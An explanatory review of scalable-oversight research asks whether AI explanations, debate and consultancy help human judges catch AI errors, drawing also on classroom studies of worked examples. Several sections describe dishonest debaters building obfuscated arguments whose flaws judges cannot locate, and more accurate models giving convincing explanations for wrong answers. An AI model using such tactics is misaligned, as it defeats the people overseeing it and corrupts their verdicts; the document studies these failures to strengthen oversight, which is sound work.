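# Can AI explanations make human judges of AI more competent?

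## Judges, aids and what counts as competence

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a 2022 definition that researchers still quote, Bowman and colleagues called it the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Developers train large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) partly on human judgments of the models' answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) observe in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that, for this to continue, those judgments must stay accurate as AI reaches and then passes expert level.

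A judge is the person, or in some experiments the AI model, that decides whether an AI's answer is right. Much of the research concerns aids, which are anything an AI gives a judge to help with that decision, such as an explanation or a hint about what to check. Whether aids make human judges more competent depends a good deal on what counts as competence, and studies differ on that.

Law and accountability keep people in the role of judge. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that an algorithm cannot bear legal responsibility for a decision as a person can, and the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Judging AI is also getting harder. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report that outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models, and they expect that people will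 need help to assess answers they could not have produced alone. Formal procedures for giving that help are still a research subject, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### A layperson and a contract

Suppose someone with no legal training has to check an AI's answer to this question. A homeowner writes to a builder and offers £8,000 for a new roof. The builder posts a letter of acceptance on Monday. The homeowner telephones on Tuesday to withdraw the offer, and the letter arrives on Wednesday. Do they have a contract? The AI answers no. In English and American law the answer is generally yes, because an acceptance sent by post takes effect when it is posted, so Tuesday's withdrawal came too late. The layperson does not know this rule and has no particular reason to suspect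 it exists.

An explanation would give the AI's reasons, which are that an acceptance binds only once the other side learns of it and that the homeowner withdrew first. These reasons sound sensible, so they could mislead a judge. A critique would name a flaw in the answer, which here is that it ignores the special rule for posted acceptances. In a debate transcript, a second AI would argue for "yes" and the first would reply. A piece of evidence might be the relevant page of a contract-law textbook, without a verdict. If a question has many possible answers, the aid may be a list of candidates with a short argument for each.

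A hint gives the judge something to look up, such as when an acceptance sent by post takes effect. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave hints like this to laypeople checking AI answers on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For one Lojban sentence, the AI-written hints included the question of what a particular word means, marked as high priority.

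An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge evaluates the output of an AI that may know more than the judge. Most experiments use one of a small family, which Kenton and colleagues set out side by side:

- In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one.
- In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer that the experimenters assign to it, usually the wrong one half the time. The judge may ask it questions.
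- In open consultancy, the single AI argues for the answer it chose itself.
- In open debate, one debater argues for the answer it would choose itself, and the other opposes it.

Everyday use of a chatbot most resembles open consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a single model because a user typically reviews one model's answer. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which introduced the term, describes a more demanding version, in which developers first train the AI to choose and defend whichever answer it can make most convincing, and then adopt the AI's choice on new questions. Recchia and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both use the simpler version, without that training.

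### Three outcomes and some failures

Assisted accuracy, which most studies report first, is the share of cases the judge gets right with the aid. The error-catching rate is the share the judge gets right among cases where the AI is wrong. It matters more for oversight because a judge who never catches an error can't improve on the AI's own answers. Retained competence is how well the judge does on new cases after the aid is removed. An aid can raise any one of these measures while lowering another.

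Deference means accepting the AI's answer without evaluating it. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling, because a programmer may distrust an AI's code and still paste it in to save time. Deference to an accurate AI is hard to detect from results alone because people who always follow it will score well, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Their review covers 22 studies that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. It excludes studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of answer.

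Calibration is the match between how sure a judge is and how often the judge is right. When a well-calibrated judge gives answers a 75% chance of being correct, three in four of them are. A judge can also be well calibrated without evaluating any answers. A judge who has heard that the AI is right three times in four, and who gives every answer a 75% chance, is perfectly calibrated without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

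Something close to this may have happened in a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, which the extended version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes. One group talked with an AI that was right on 75% of questions, and another read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking with it. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the group without the arguments deferred more to the AI and had the better Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so it reflects both calibration and accuracy.

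### The accuracy identity

Let p be the AI's accuracy, q1 the judge's accuracy on cases where the AI is right, and q0 the judge's accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong, which is the error-catching rate. Shi and colleagues use the same two conditional rates. Every case falls into one group or the other, so

accuracy = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0.

Suppose the layperson judges many contract questions, each with two possible answers. Unaided, the layperson scores 55% whether the AI is right or wrong. (The 192 people in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment also averaged 55% before they consulted the AI.) The AI then adds a fluent explanation to each of its answers. When the AI is right, the explanation usually persuades the layperson, and q1 rises to 90%. When the AI is wrong, the explanation persuades nearly as often, and q0 falls to 20%.

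If the AI is right 75% of the time, assisted accuracy is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 72.5%, which is 17.5 points above the unaided score. If a study reported only those two scores, the explanation would look like a success. But a judge who always accepted the AI's answer would have scored 75%. Of the 25 wrong answers in every 100, the layperson catches 5 with the explanation and would have caught about 14 without it.

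With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanation leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged at 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 55%. In general, if the AI is right with probability p, an aid changes the judge's accuracy by p times the change in q1 (accuracy when the AI is right) plus (1 − p) times the change in q0 (accuracy when the AI is wrong). Here q1 rises by 35 points and q0 falls by 35, so accuracy changes by 35 × (2p − 1) points, which is a gain only if p is above 50%.

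Comparing the judge with simply deferring to the AI gives a second threshold. The judge gains over deference by catching the AI's errors, in a share (1 − p)·q0 of all cases, and loses by overturning its right answers, in a share p·(1 − q1). With this aid, the gains exceed the losses only when p is below two thirds. The explanation is therefore the best available option only when the AI's accuracy is between 50% and about 67%, and at the top of that range it does no better than the AI alone.

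| AI's accuracy (p) | Unaided judge | Judge with the aid | Pure deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 62% | 60% |
| 75% | 55% | 72.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 55% | 83% | 90% |

The numbers above are invented, but two studies found similar trade-offs. In Shi and colleagues' study, assisted raters caught 20.6% of errors with one aid and 36.7% without it. Berger and colleagues found a trade-off when they changed the procedure rather than adding an aid. They compared ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides whenever the two disagree. This arrangement did 10.4 percentage points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases across their ten datasets, and the arrangement came out about 4.5 points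 ahead overall. The 10.4-point and 11.9-point differences imply that the two methods would break even at an AI accuracy of roughly 53%.

### Telling right from wrong, or just giving way

A rise in q1 together with a fall in q0 is what one would expect if the aid made the judge more willing to agree and did nothing else. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates willingness from skill. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. They assume that the judge forms an opinion first and keeps it whenever the AI agrees. All the action is then in the disagreements. Let h be the judge's unaided accuracy, HR the rate at which the judge switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and FAR the rate at which the judge switches when the AI is wrong. For a question with two answers,

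q1 = h + (1 − h)·HR and q0 = h·(1 − FAR).

With h at 55%, the layperson in the worked example must switch to the AI's answer in 78% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 64% of those where it is wrong. In signal detection theory, the difference between these two rates, after converting each to a z-score, is the judge's discrimination, d′. Here d′ is about 0.4, and it would be zero for a judge who switched at random. Response bias is a separate measure of how readily the judge switches overall.

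Real judges are not always as willing to take advice as the imaginary layperson. Across Berger and colleagues' datasets, which cover tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, people who disagreed with the AI switched in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Their d′ on these pooled rates is also about 0.4, so they told sound advice from unsound about as well as the layperson but were far more reluctant to take it. Taking more advice would have made them more accurate wherever the AI was the better judge, even if they got no better at telling the two apart.

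*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues from the same theory that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement miss whether an AI tool's design has changed how much evidence a person demands. To improve discrimination itself, an aid presumably has to supply something the judge lacked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists two relevant preconditions for noticing a problem: the relevant cues must be accessible, and the person must be able to detect them. The layperson's explanation doesn't make the cue accessible, because it never mentions the post. The textbook page shows the cue, although a reader in a hurry may still miss it.

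### Baselines and error rates

Every protocol needs to be compared with both an unaided judge and a judge who always defers to the AI. Many experiments have made the deferring judge easy to beat. In consultancy the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues, who found that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks, say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Roger had already urged researchers to check that debate improves on open consultancy, which is simpler to run. Recchia and colleagues also want protocols compared with both open consultancy and simple deference.

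The even split gives an experiment equal statistical power on right and wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues chose it to imitate a worst case, in which human feedback during training cannot distinguish the two. A commenter replying to Roger's post adds that judges may stop paying attention once a model becomes reasonably trustworthy, so supervisors might concentrate on the cases where errors are likely, which would push the odds back towards even. But the split cannot show how judges behave when they know that the AI is usually right, as most people who use one do.

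A protocol may beat both baselines even if the judge can't evaluate the AI's answers to unfamiliar questions. For example, a layperson might know the answers to 20% of the contract questions and guess the rest, scoring 60% unaided. If an AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, this person can answer the familiar 20% and defer to the AI on the others, scoring 20% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%. That is better than either would score alone, but the judge catches the AI's errors only on questions they could already answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of a well-known result by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with an AI beat both the AI and unassisted people. On the general-knowledge questions in that experiment, accuracy was highest when people exchanged no messages with the AI. The strategy becomes less useful as AI improves, because fewer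 of the AI's errors will be on questions the judge can already answer.

Differences in the AI's error rate also make studies harder to compare. The AI was right in 77% of Berger and colleagues' cases and 65% of Shi and colleagues', while the standard consultancy design fixes the figure at 50%. If the explanation from the worked example were used in each setting, with q1 and q0 unchanged, assisted accuracy would be about 74%, 66% and 55%. A reader who saw only these totals might attribute the gap to the participants or the tasks. In practice q1 and q0 would probably change too, since people who expect the AI to be right have reason to accept more of what it says.

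### After the aid has gone

The identity describes a judge who still has the aid. Measuring retained competence requires testing the judge later without it. Teaching researchers similarly distinguish performance during practice from lasting learning. The test also needs a control group of judges who never used the aid, because dependence means doing worse without the aid than if one had never used it.

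Suppose two groups of laypeople both start at 55% accuracy when checking answers about contracts. For a month, one group practises with the AI's explanations and the other without them. On fresh questions, with no aid for either group, the first scores 58% and the second 64%. The first group has improved by 3 points but is 6 points below where it would have been without the explanations. Testing only that group before and after the month would show the improvement but not the shortfall.

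Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a single failure of judgment, from dependence, a lasting habit of letting the AI replace one's own thinking, and they note that each can occur without the other. Someone who spends a year accepting answers that all happen to be correct has never overrelied, but may have lost the ability to check them. The result of a later test also depends on which skill it measures. A layperson who has learned that an acceptance sent by post is binding once posted will do better on questions about letters. One who has picked up the habit of asking which rule an answer leaves out may do no better at answering questions alone, but may still be better at judging the next answer an AI gives.

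## Theory: when an explanation makes an answer easier to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. It may take a long time to find the way out of a large maze, but anyone can trace a proposed path and see whether it crosses a wall. Likewise, the layperson in the contract example could recognize the rule on posted acceptances in a minute if shown the right textbook page. If many hard questions are like this, people could supervise an AI that knows far more than they do.

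### The case for debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) develops this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. Questions that a judge can answer alone resemble the class P, whose problems a computer can solve in reasonable time. Questions on which the judge can only check a proposed answer resemble the class NP. If an answer has flaws that the judge would miss, a second AI could point them out, the first could dispute the criticism, and so on. If both AIs argue perfectly and have enough turns, a judge who can solve only problems in P can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and includes the problem of finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go.

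Debate does this by following one line of argument instead of all of them. Suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. It must also state how many of them lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the AI's opponent picks that half. The AI then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds the dispute is over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In the contract example, the opponent would cite the rule on posted acceptances, and the dispute would then be over whether that rule exists, which one page of a textbook could settle.

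All this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. They ran a small test in which two AIs argued over which digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the AIs chose to reveal. The classifier could identify 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. The honest AI won 88.9% of debates when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the dishonest one didn't have to commit to a digit.

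Human judges bring difficulties that a classifier does not. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. They must also follow an unfamiliar rule, that a debater loses if any one of their points is refuted, however persuasive the others were. The rule keeps debates short, since they would otherwise have to cover every point. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) discusses a related rule from the original proposal, under which judges vote against any debater they catch in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than truths, this second rule makes honesty the best strategy. But debaters also make honest mistakes, such as misreading a text, and a judge may not be able to tell these from lies.

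The judge also has to understand the last point in dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the last disputed step is a short inference full of terms the judge has never seen. A person can sometimes check the logic of such a step without knowing the terms, but the researchers leave open whether people can do this reliably, or whether a debater could hide a flaw from the judge. Their theory implies that above some level of judging ability, only the AIs' ability limits what debate can achieve, but they do not know whether people reach that level.

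### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported a different problem in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that contains a fatal error but gives no clue to where the error is. They named this problem obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

A standard example uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides its possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know that one of these ten statements is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. The honest debater can only guess which range to challenge, and will probably lose. A judge who accepts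 any argument that isn't refuted then reaches the wrong verdict.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) reply in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a debate that changes who has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true rather than attacking it. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. It breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a human judges the last small claim. If the prover named the right direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

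Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, so the estimate will be only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw nobody can find, whereas the same argument would probably have won an ordinary debate.

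But some correct arguments now fail, because the estimator can also put low probabilities on many true subclaims. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of those favorable studies would remove the majority, so the claim that most studies favor the drug has ρ = 4. A proof that needs every one of 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, because a single error defeats it. The protocol is therefore much better suited to evidence from many sources than to long chains of deduction.

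An honest estimator wins on average even against unstable arguments, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. This guarantee depends on keeping the number of subclaims per round small, because the estimator's computation grows exponentially with that number. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The guarantee applies to the average over many debates. That is enough to reward honesty during training, but a judge can't use it to tell whether the verdict in a particular debate is right. The protocol makes the judge's task smaller, but the theory doesn't imply that the judge becomes more skilled.

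### When an explanation carries information

Most people who use AI see one explanation and no opponent. Such an explanation can inform them only if it tends to look different for right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule makes this precise. After a judge sees a convincing explanation,

odds that the answer is right = prior odds × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, which gives prior odds of 3 to 1, and that 90% of its right answers come with a convincing explanation. If 80% of its wrong answers do too, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. The odds rise to 3.375 to 1, so a convincing explanation raises the judge's belief that the answer is right only from 75% to 77%. If just 30% of wrong answers come with one, the ratio is 3, the odds rise to 9 to 1, and the judge's belief rises to 90%.

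| Wrong answers with a convincing explanation | Belief after a convincing explanation | Belief after an unconvincing one | Best achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 77% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 84% | 38% | 80% |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 85% |

The last column assumes a judge who knows these rates and has nothing else to go on. At 80%, an answer with an unconvincing explanation is still more likely right than wrong, so the judge does best by accepting every answer, as if there were no explanations. The layperson in the contract example had these rates but rejected the answers with unconvincing explanations, and scored 72.5%. At 30%, the judge does better by rejecting those answers, which catches 70% of the AI's errors.

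With an AI that is right 75% of the time, explanations can improve verdicts only if fewer than 70% of wrong answers get a convincing one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 10%. The more accurate the AI, the more reliably its explanations must expose wrong answers before a judge can do better than accepting every answer. A judge who underestimates how often wrong answers sound convincing will also be overconfident. For example, a judge who believes that 30% of wrong answers sound convincing, when 80% do, will feel 90% sure of answers that have a 77% chance of being right.

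### Explanations that allow verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. The goal is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Even an AI that is usually wrong can help achieve this. In the paper's example, someone who scores 80% alone would reach 82% with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, provided its explanations always showed which answers were right. The person would accept the correct 10% and solve the rest unaided.

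Most explanations in the research literature describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. Highlighting can help a reader verify a fact. If the question is where Einstein was born and the AI highlights "Ulm" in a trusted biography, the reader can see that the answer is right. Highlighting works badly for deciding whether a film review is favorable, because an AI can highlight real praise and overlook a damning last paragraph. Fok and Weld describe such errors as plausible but wrong. A faulty explanation may also lead the user to reject a correct answer.

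Small changes to a question can stop an explanation from making the answer easier to check. A highlighted path proves that a maze has a way out, but not that the path is the shortest one. Fok and Weld suggest that to verify this, the user would need to see the best path to every exit. The user also needs enough knowledge to recognize a solution. Someone tracing a path has to know that it can't cross walls, and a layperson lacks the corresponding knowledge of contract law.

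Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five cases where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, the person and AI together beat either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, the pattern depends on Fok and Weld's own judgments about which explanations allowed verification. One of the five successes also comes from the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people may have gained partly by deferring to the AI on unfamiliar questions.

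Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned the idea into a measure called error verifiability. They sort answers into four groups by whether the AI was right and whether a rater judged the answer correctly without the explanation. They then measure how accurately raters judge the answers in each group with the explanation, and average the four results with equal weight. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

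With three AI models as raters, training that made models far more accurate left error verifiability flat or lowered it. One model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose by 56 percentage points during training, while its error verifiability barely changed. When developers trained this model on preferences between answers, raters became worse at judging its wrong answers. If raters had misjudged a wrong answer without an explanation, they judged it correctly with one 72% of the time before this training and 60% after. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have the least verifiable explanations. More accurate models seem to give convincing explanations for a larger share of their wrong answers, even before anyone trains them specifically to persuade.

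Adding information to explanations reliably helped, but rewriting them in a clearer style or making them sound less certain did not. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each solution with alternatives and point out disagreements, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and flag the false ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

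Nineteen students who had passed a mathematics test judged 83.6% of answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The AI raters improved from 55% to 85% when they saw explanations, but they did equally well without them if they could reason before judging. Explanations may therefore help weaker judges more, although these results don't show whether that holds for people.

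### The price of checking

A judge who could verify an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a decision in which people weigh effort against reward. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer. On this account, people check more when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow or the reward for being right is large.

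Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path, which ran through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first experiment, explanations reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They made no difference in 10-by-10 mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in 25-by-25 mazes, where the researchers had expected a benefit. Other experiments found less overreliance when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers earned more money. People also valued explanations more for harder mazes.

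Overreliance therefore depends partly on whether checking seems worth the effort, not just on habit. The account also suggests that people will check less as AI improves. The benefit of a check depends on the chance that the AI is wrong, so raising its accuracy from 80% to 95% cuts the expected benefit to a quarter of what it was. Mazes are easier to check than many other tasks, however, because anyone can see a line cross a wall. A layperson could reread a legal argument many times without seeing which rule it leaves out.

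### Many small checks

Even a willing and capable judge may not have time to check all of a long answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when checking parts of it is enough. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists every requirement, for instance that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails.

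If one of 20 requirements fails, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing it, whatever the AI replies. The organizer would need 59 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be quicker. Random checks save work only if each has a good chance of exposing a false claim. For example, when large tables of numbers are multiplied, a short random test catches a wrong product at least half the time.

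People also make mistakes while checking. Let c be the lowest probability that a person carries out a check correctly, and q the highest probability that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. A false claim then passes the person's check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). More checks make false claims less likely to pass, but they also give true claims more chances to fail. If the AI always answers properly and c is 90%, the theory guarantees only a 59% chance that a true claim passes five checks.

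In the paper's worked example, five short tests of a multiplication leave a 3.3% risk of accepting a wrong product, compared with 6.2% for redoing the whole calculation once. This advantage depends on how demanding each task is assumed to be. If the full calculation were half as demanding, its risk would fall to 3.4%.

In this theory, the human needs a test with a known chance of exposing false claims, and enough time, attention and expertise to carry it out. There must also be a limit on how often the human errs, and it must hold however the AI words its answers. The simulations that accompany the theory used only AI models, so the human error rates remain assumptions. Asking the AI for clarification may help the person decide what to check next, but it does not count as evidence. Most follow-up questions to a chatbot are probably requests for clarification.

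### What to expect of novices

Novices find tasks harder than experts do, so a good explanation should save them more work and give them more reason to use it. But they also know less about what a correct answer looks like, which makes an explanation harder for them to check. Novices should therefore gain most from explanations when a problem is hard to solve but anyone can recognize a correct solution. On specialist questions, aids that supply missing knowledge, such as a textbook page or a pointed hint, should help more than aids that argue for an answer.

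If a novice can't check any part of a fluent explanation, it should make them more likely to accept the answer whether it is right or wrong, as in the contract example. Debate should do better if the opposing AI can find the flaw and explain it in terms the novice understands. It should lose this advantage when the flaw is hard to find or when only an expert can judge the last disputed point.

These predictions all concern a judge who still has the aid. The theories don't imply that checking an answer teaches anyone to produce one or to judge the next without help. A person who has traced fifty highlighted paths through mazes may be no better at solving the next maze alone.

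## Classroom experiments on worked solutions and struggle

Education researchers have argued for about forty years over whether people learn more by reading a correct solution or by struggling to find one. A worked example, which gives students a problem and its full solution, resembles an AI's answer with a step-by-step explanation. The experiments usually end with a test that students take without help, so they measure what students can still do on their own. Studies of AI aids mostly report how accurate people are while using the aid.

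### Studying a solution instead of searching for one

In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), Sweller and Cooper questioned mathematics teachers' long-held assumption that students learn to solve problems mainly by solving a lot of them. The paper describes five experiments. The first compared Year 9, Year 11 and university students. Those with more experience were better at remembering equations and at telling apart equations that look alike but need different methods. This fits the idea that skill in algebra consists largely of schemas, which are patterns in memory that let a person recognize a type of problem and recall the steps for solving it.

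In the other four experiments, Sweller and Cooper tested whether worked examples help novices acquire schemas. In a typical experiment of this kind, one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems, another only solves problems, and both then take a test (The Learning Scientists, *Worked Examples*). Sweller and Cooper's students got through the examples much faster than conventional problems, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Matuschak's notes on the paper, when both groups had the same study time, the examples group took about half as long on the test and made a fifth as many errors.

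These gains appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. For instance, a student who has studied how to solve (a + b)/c = d for a should find it easy to solve (x + y)/z = w for x. But the example may not help with a/c + b = d, which needs the same two operations in the opposite order.

Sweller later developed cognitive load theory, which explains the benefit through the limits of working memory, the part of memory that holds the few items a person can think about at once. A novice without a schema compares the current equation with the goal, looks for a step that narrows the gap, and repeats this after every step. According to Matuschak's notes on *Cognitive load during problem solving* (1988), Sweller argued that this search may leave too little capacity for learning the pattern. The novice can then solve a problem and still fail to recognize the next one of its kind.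 A worked example removes the search, which leaves more capacity for learning the pattern.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found that worked examples raised scores by g = 0.48. That is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with examples outscores about 68% of students without them. The benefit was medium-sized both for students meeting a topic for the first time and for students practising it. Correct examples alone worked better than incorrect examples alone or a mixture of the two.

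### Explaining the steps

A student can read a whole solution without understanding why any of the steps is there, so teachers often prompt students to explain the steps to themselves. In the algebra example, a teacher might ask why one multiplies by c before subtracting b.

Two meta-analyses seem to disagree about whether it helps to prompt students to explain material to themselves. Bisra and colleagues pooled 69 results in 2018 and found a benefit of g = 0.55. Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less with these prompts than without them.

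But the two teams asked different questions. Bisra and colleagues studied prompts in many kinds of task, and the benefit varied widely. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists their results as 0.79 for studying text, 0.48 for solving problems and 0.36 for studying worked examples, so the overall figure overstates the benefit for worked examples. Barbieri and colleagues compared one set of results with another, and the sets may differ in more than the prompts. If prompts tended to accompany harder material or incorrect examples, for instance, they would seem less effective than they are. Barbieri and colleagues' finding also doesn't mean that students with examples and prompts learned less than students who only solved problems.

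The benefit also seems to depend on what the prompt asks for. In the same list, prompts asking students to conceptualize the material produced a benefit of 0.87, and prompts asking them to justify something produced 0.42. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate gains on tests straight after the lesson, but less evidence that prompts work reliably in ordinary classrooms.

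QIC-WD's *Self Explanation in Training* (2021), a summary for people who train child-welfare workers, concludes from Bisra and colleagues' results that learners gain more from producing an explanation than from receiving an instructor's. If the same is true of judges, an AI that explains its own answer may be doing work that the judge would have learned from doing.

### Help that stops helping

Guidance that helps novices stops helping people who already have the schema, and can even harm them. Researchers call this expertise reversal. Someone who has the schema must still read a detailed solution and fit it to what they know, which uses up attention for little benefit. Too much support may also make capable students feel that they have no freedom and so lose interest.

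Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports the main results of a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which covers 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505, where d is a measure similar to g). Students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support would outscore about 69% of novices with low support, while the average knowledgeable student with high support would outscore only about a third of similar students with low support. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

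An experiment that ignores prior knowledge can miss both effects. If these figures applied and half the participants were novices and half were knowledgeable, the average benefit of support would be about 0.04. The experimenters would probably conclude that support makes no difference, when it had helped half the participants and held back the others. Prior knowledge is a matter of degree, which is a reason to measure it instead of sorting people by job title.

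### Failing first

Productive failure reverses the usual order of a lesson. Students try a problem they don't yet know how to solve, usually fail, and then learn the solution from a teacher. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) illustrates the method with an experiment that Kapur ran with 133 ninth-grade students at a public school in Singapore. The topic was standard deviation, which none of the students had studied.

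One group began with a table of the goals that three football strikers had scored in each of 20 seasons. The students had 40 minutes to invent a formula showing which striker was the most consistent. Kapur designed the numbers so that students could see for themselves when an idea failed. Each striker averages 14 goals a season, with a best season of 19 and a worst of 9, so neither the average nor the range can separate them. A student who has tried both has a reason to look at how the goals are distributed between those extremes. The standard deviations differ, at about 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 goals.

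The groups of students produced six solutions on average, but none found the standard formula or any other consistent and effective one. The teacher then compared their solutions with one another and worked through the standard formula. Then the students practised on three more problems.

The remaining students had the same teacher and the same number of lessons but were taught the formula first. The teacher explained it through worked examples, and after each one the students solved a similar problem and discussed their errors. They then worked on the strikers problem and the three practice problems.

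On a test the next day, the students who had failed first calculated standard deviations as well as the others. They did better on questions about why the formula has the form it does, and on problems where they had to adapt it to an idea they hadn't been taught. Kapur and Roll think this is because the first attempt teaches students what a solution has to achieve. A student who has wondered how to compare a striker with 20 seasons to one with 10 will see why the formula divides by the number of seasons.

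Students who produced more solutions also learned more, though more capable students may do better at both. Because Kapur assigned whole classes to each method, differences between the classes may explain part of the result.

Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis, which Kapur and Roll summarize, covers 53 studies with 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. Trying a problem before instruction improved understanding and transfer to new problems by g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), but made no difference to procedural skill (g = −0.03). The benefit reached g = 0.58 when lessons closely followed the design principles of productive failure. Instruction first worked slightly better for children in grades 2 to 5 and for general skills, such as how to design a fair experiment. Kapur and Roll advise teachers to save productive failure for three to five big ideas in a semester.

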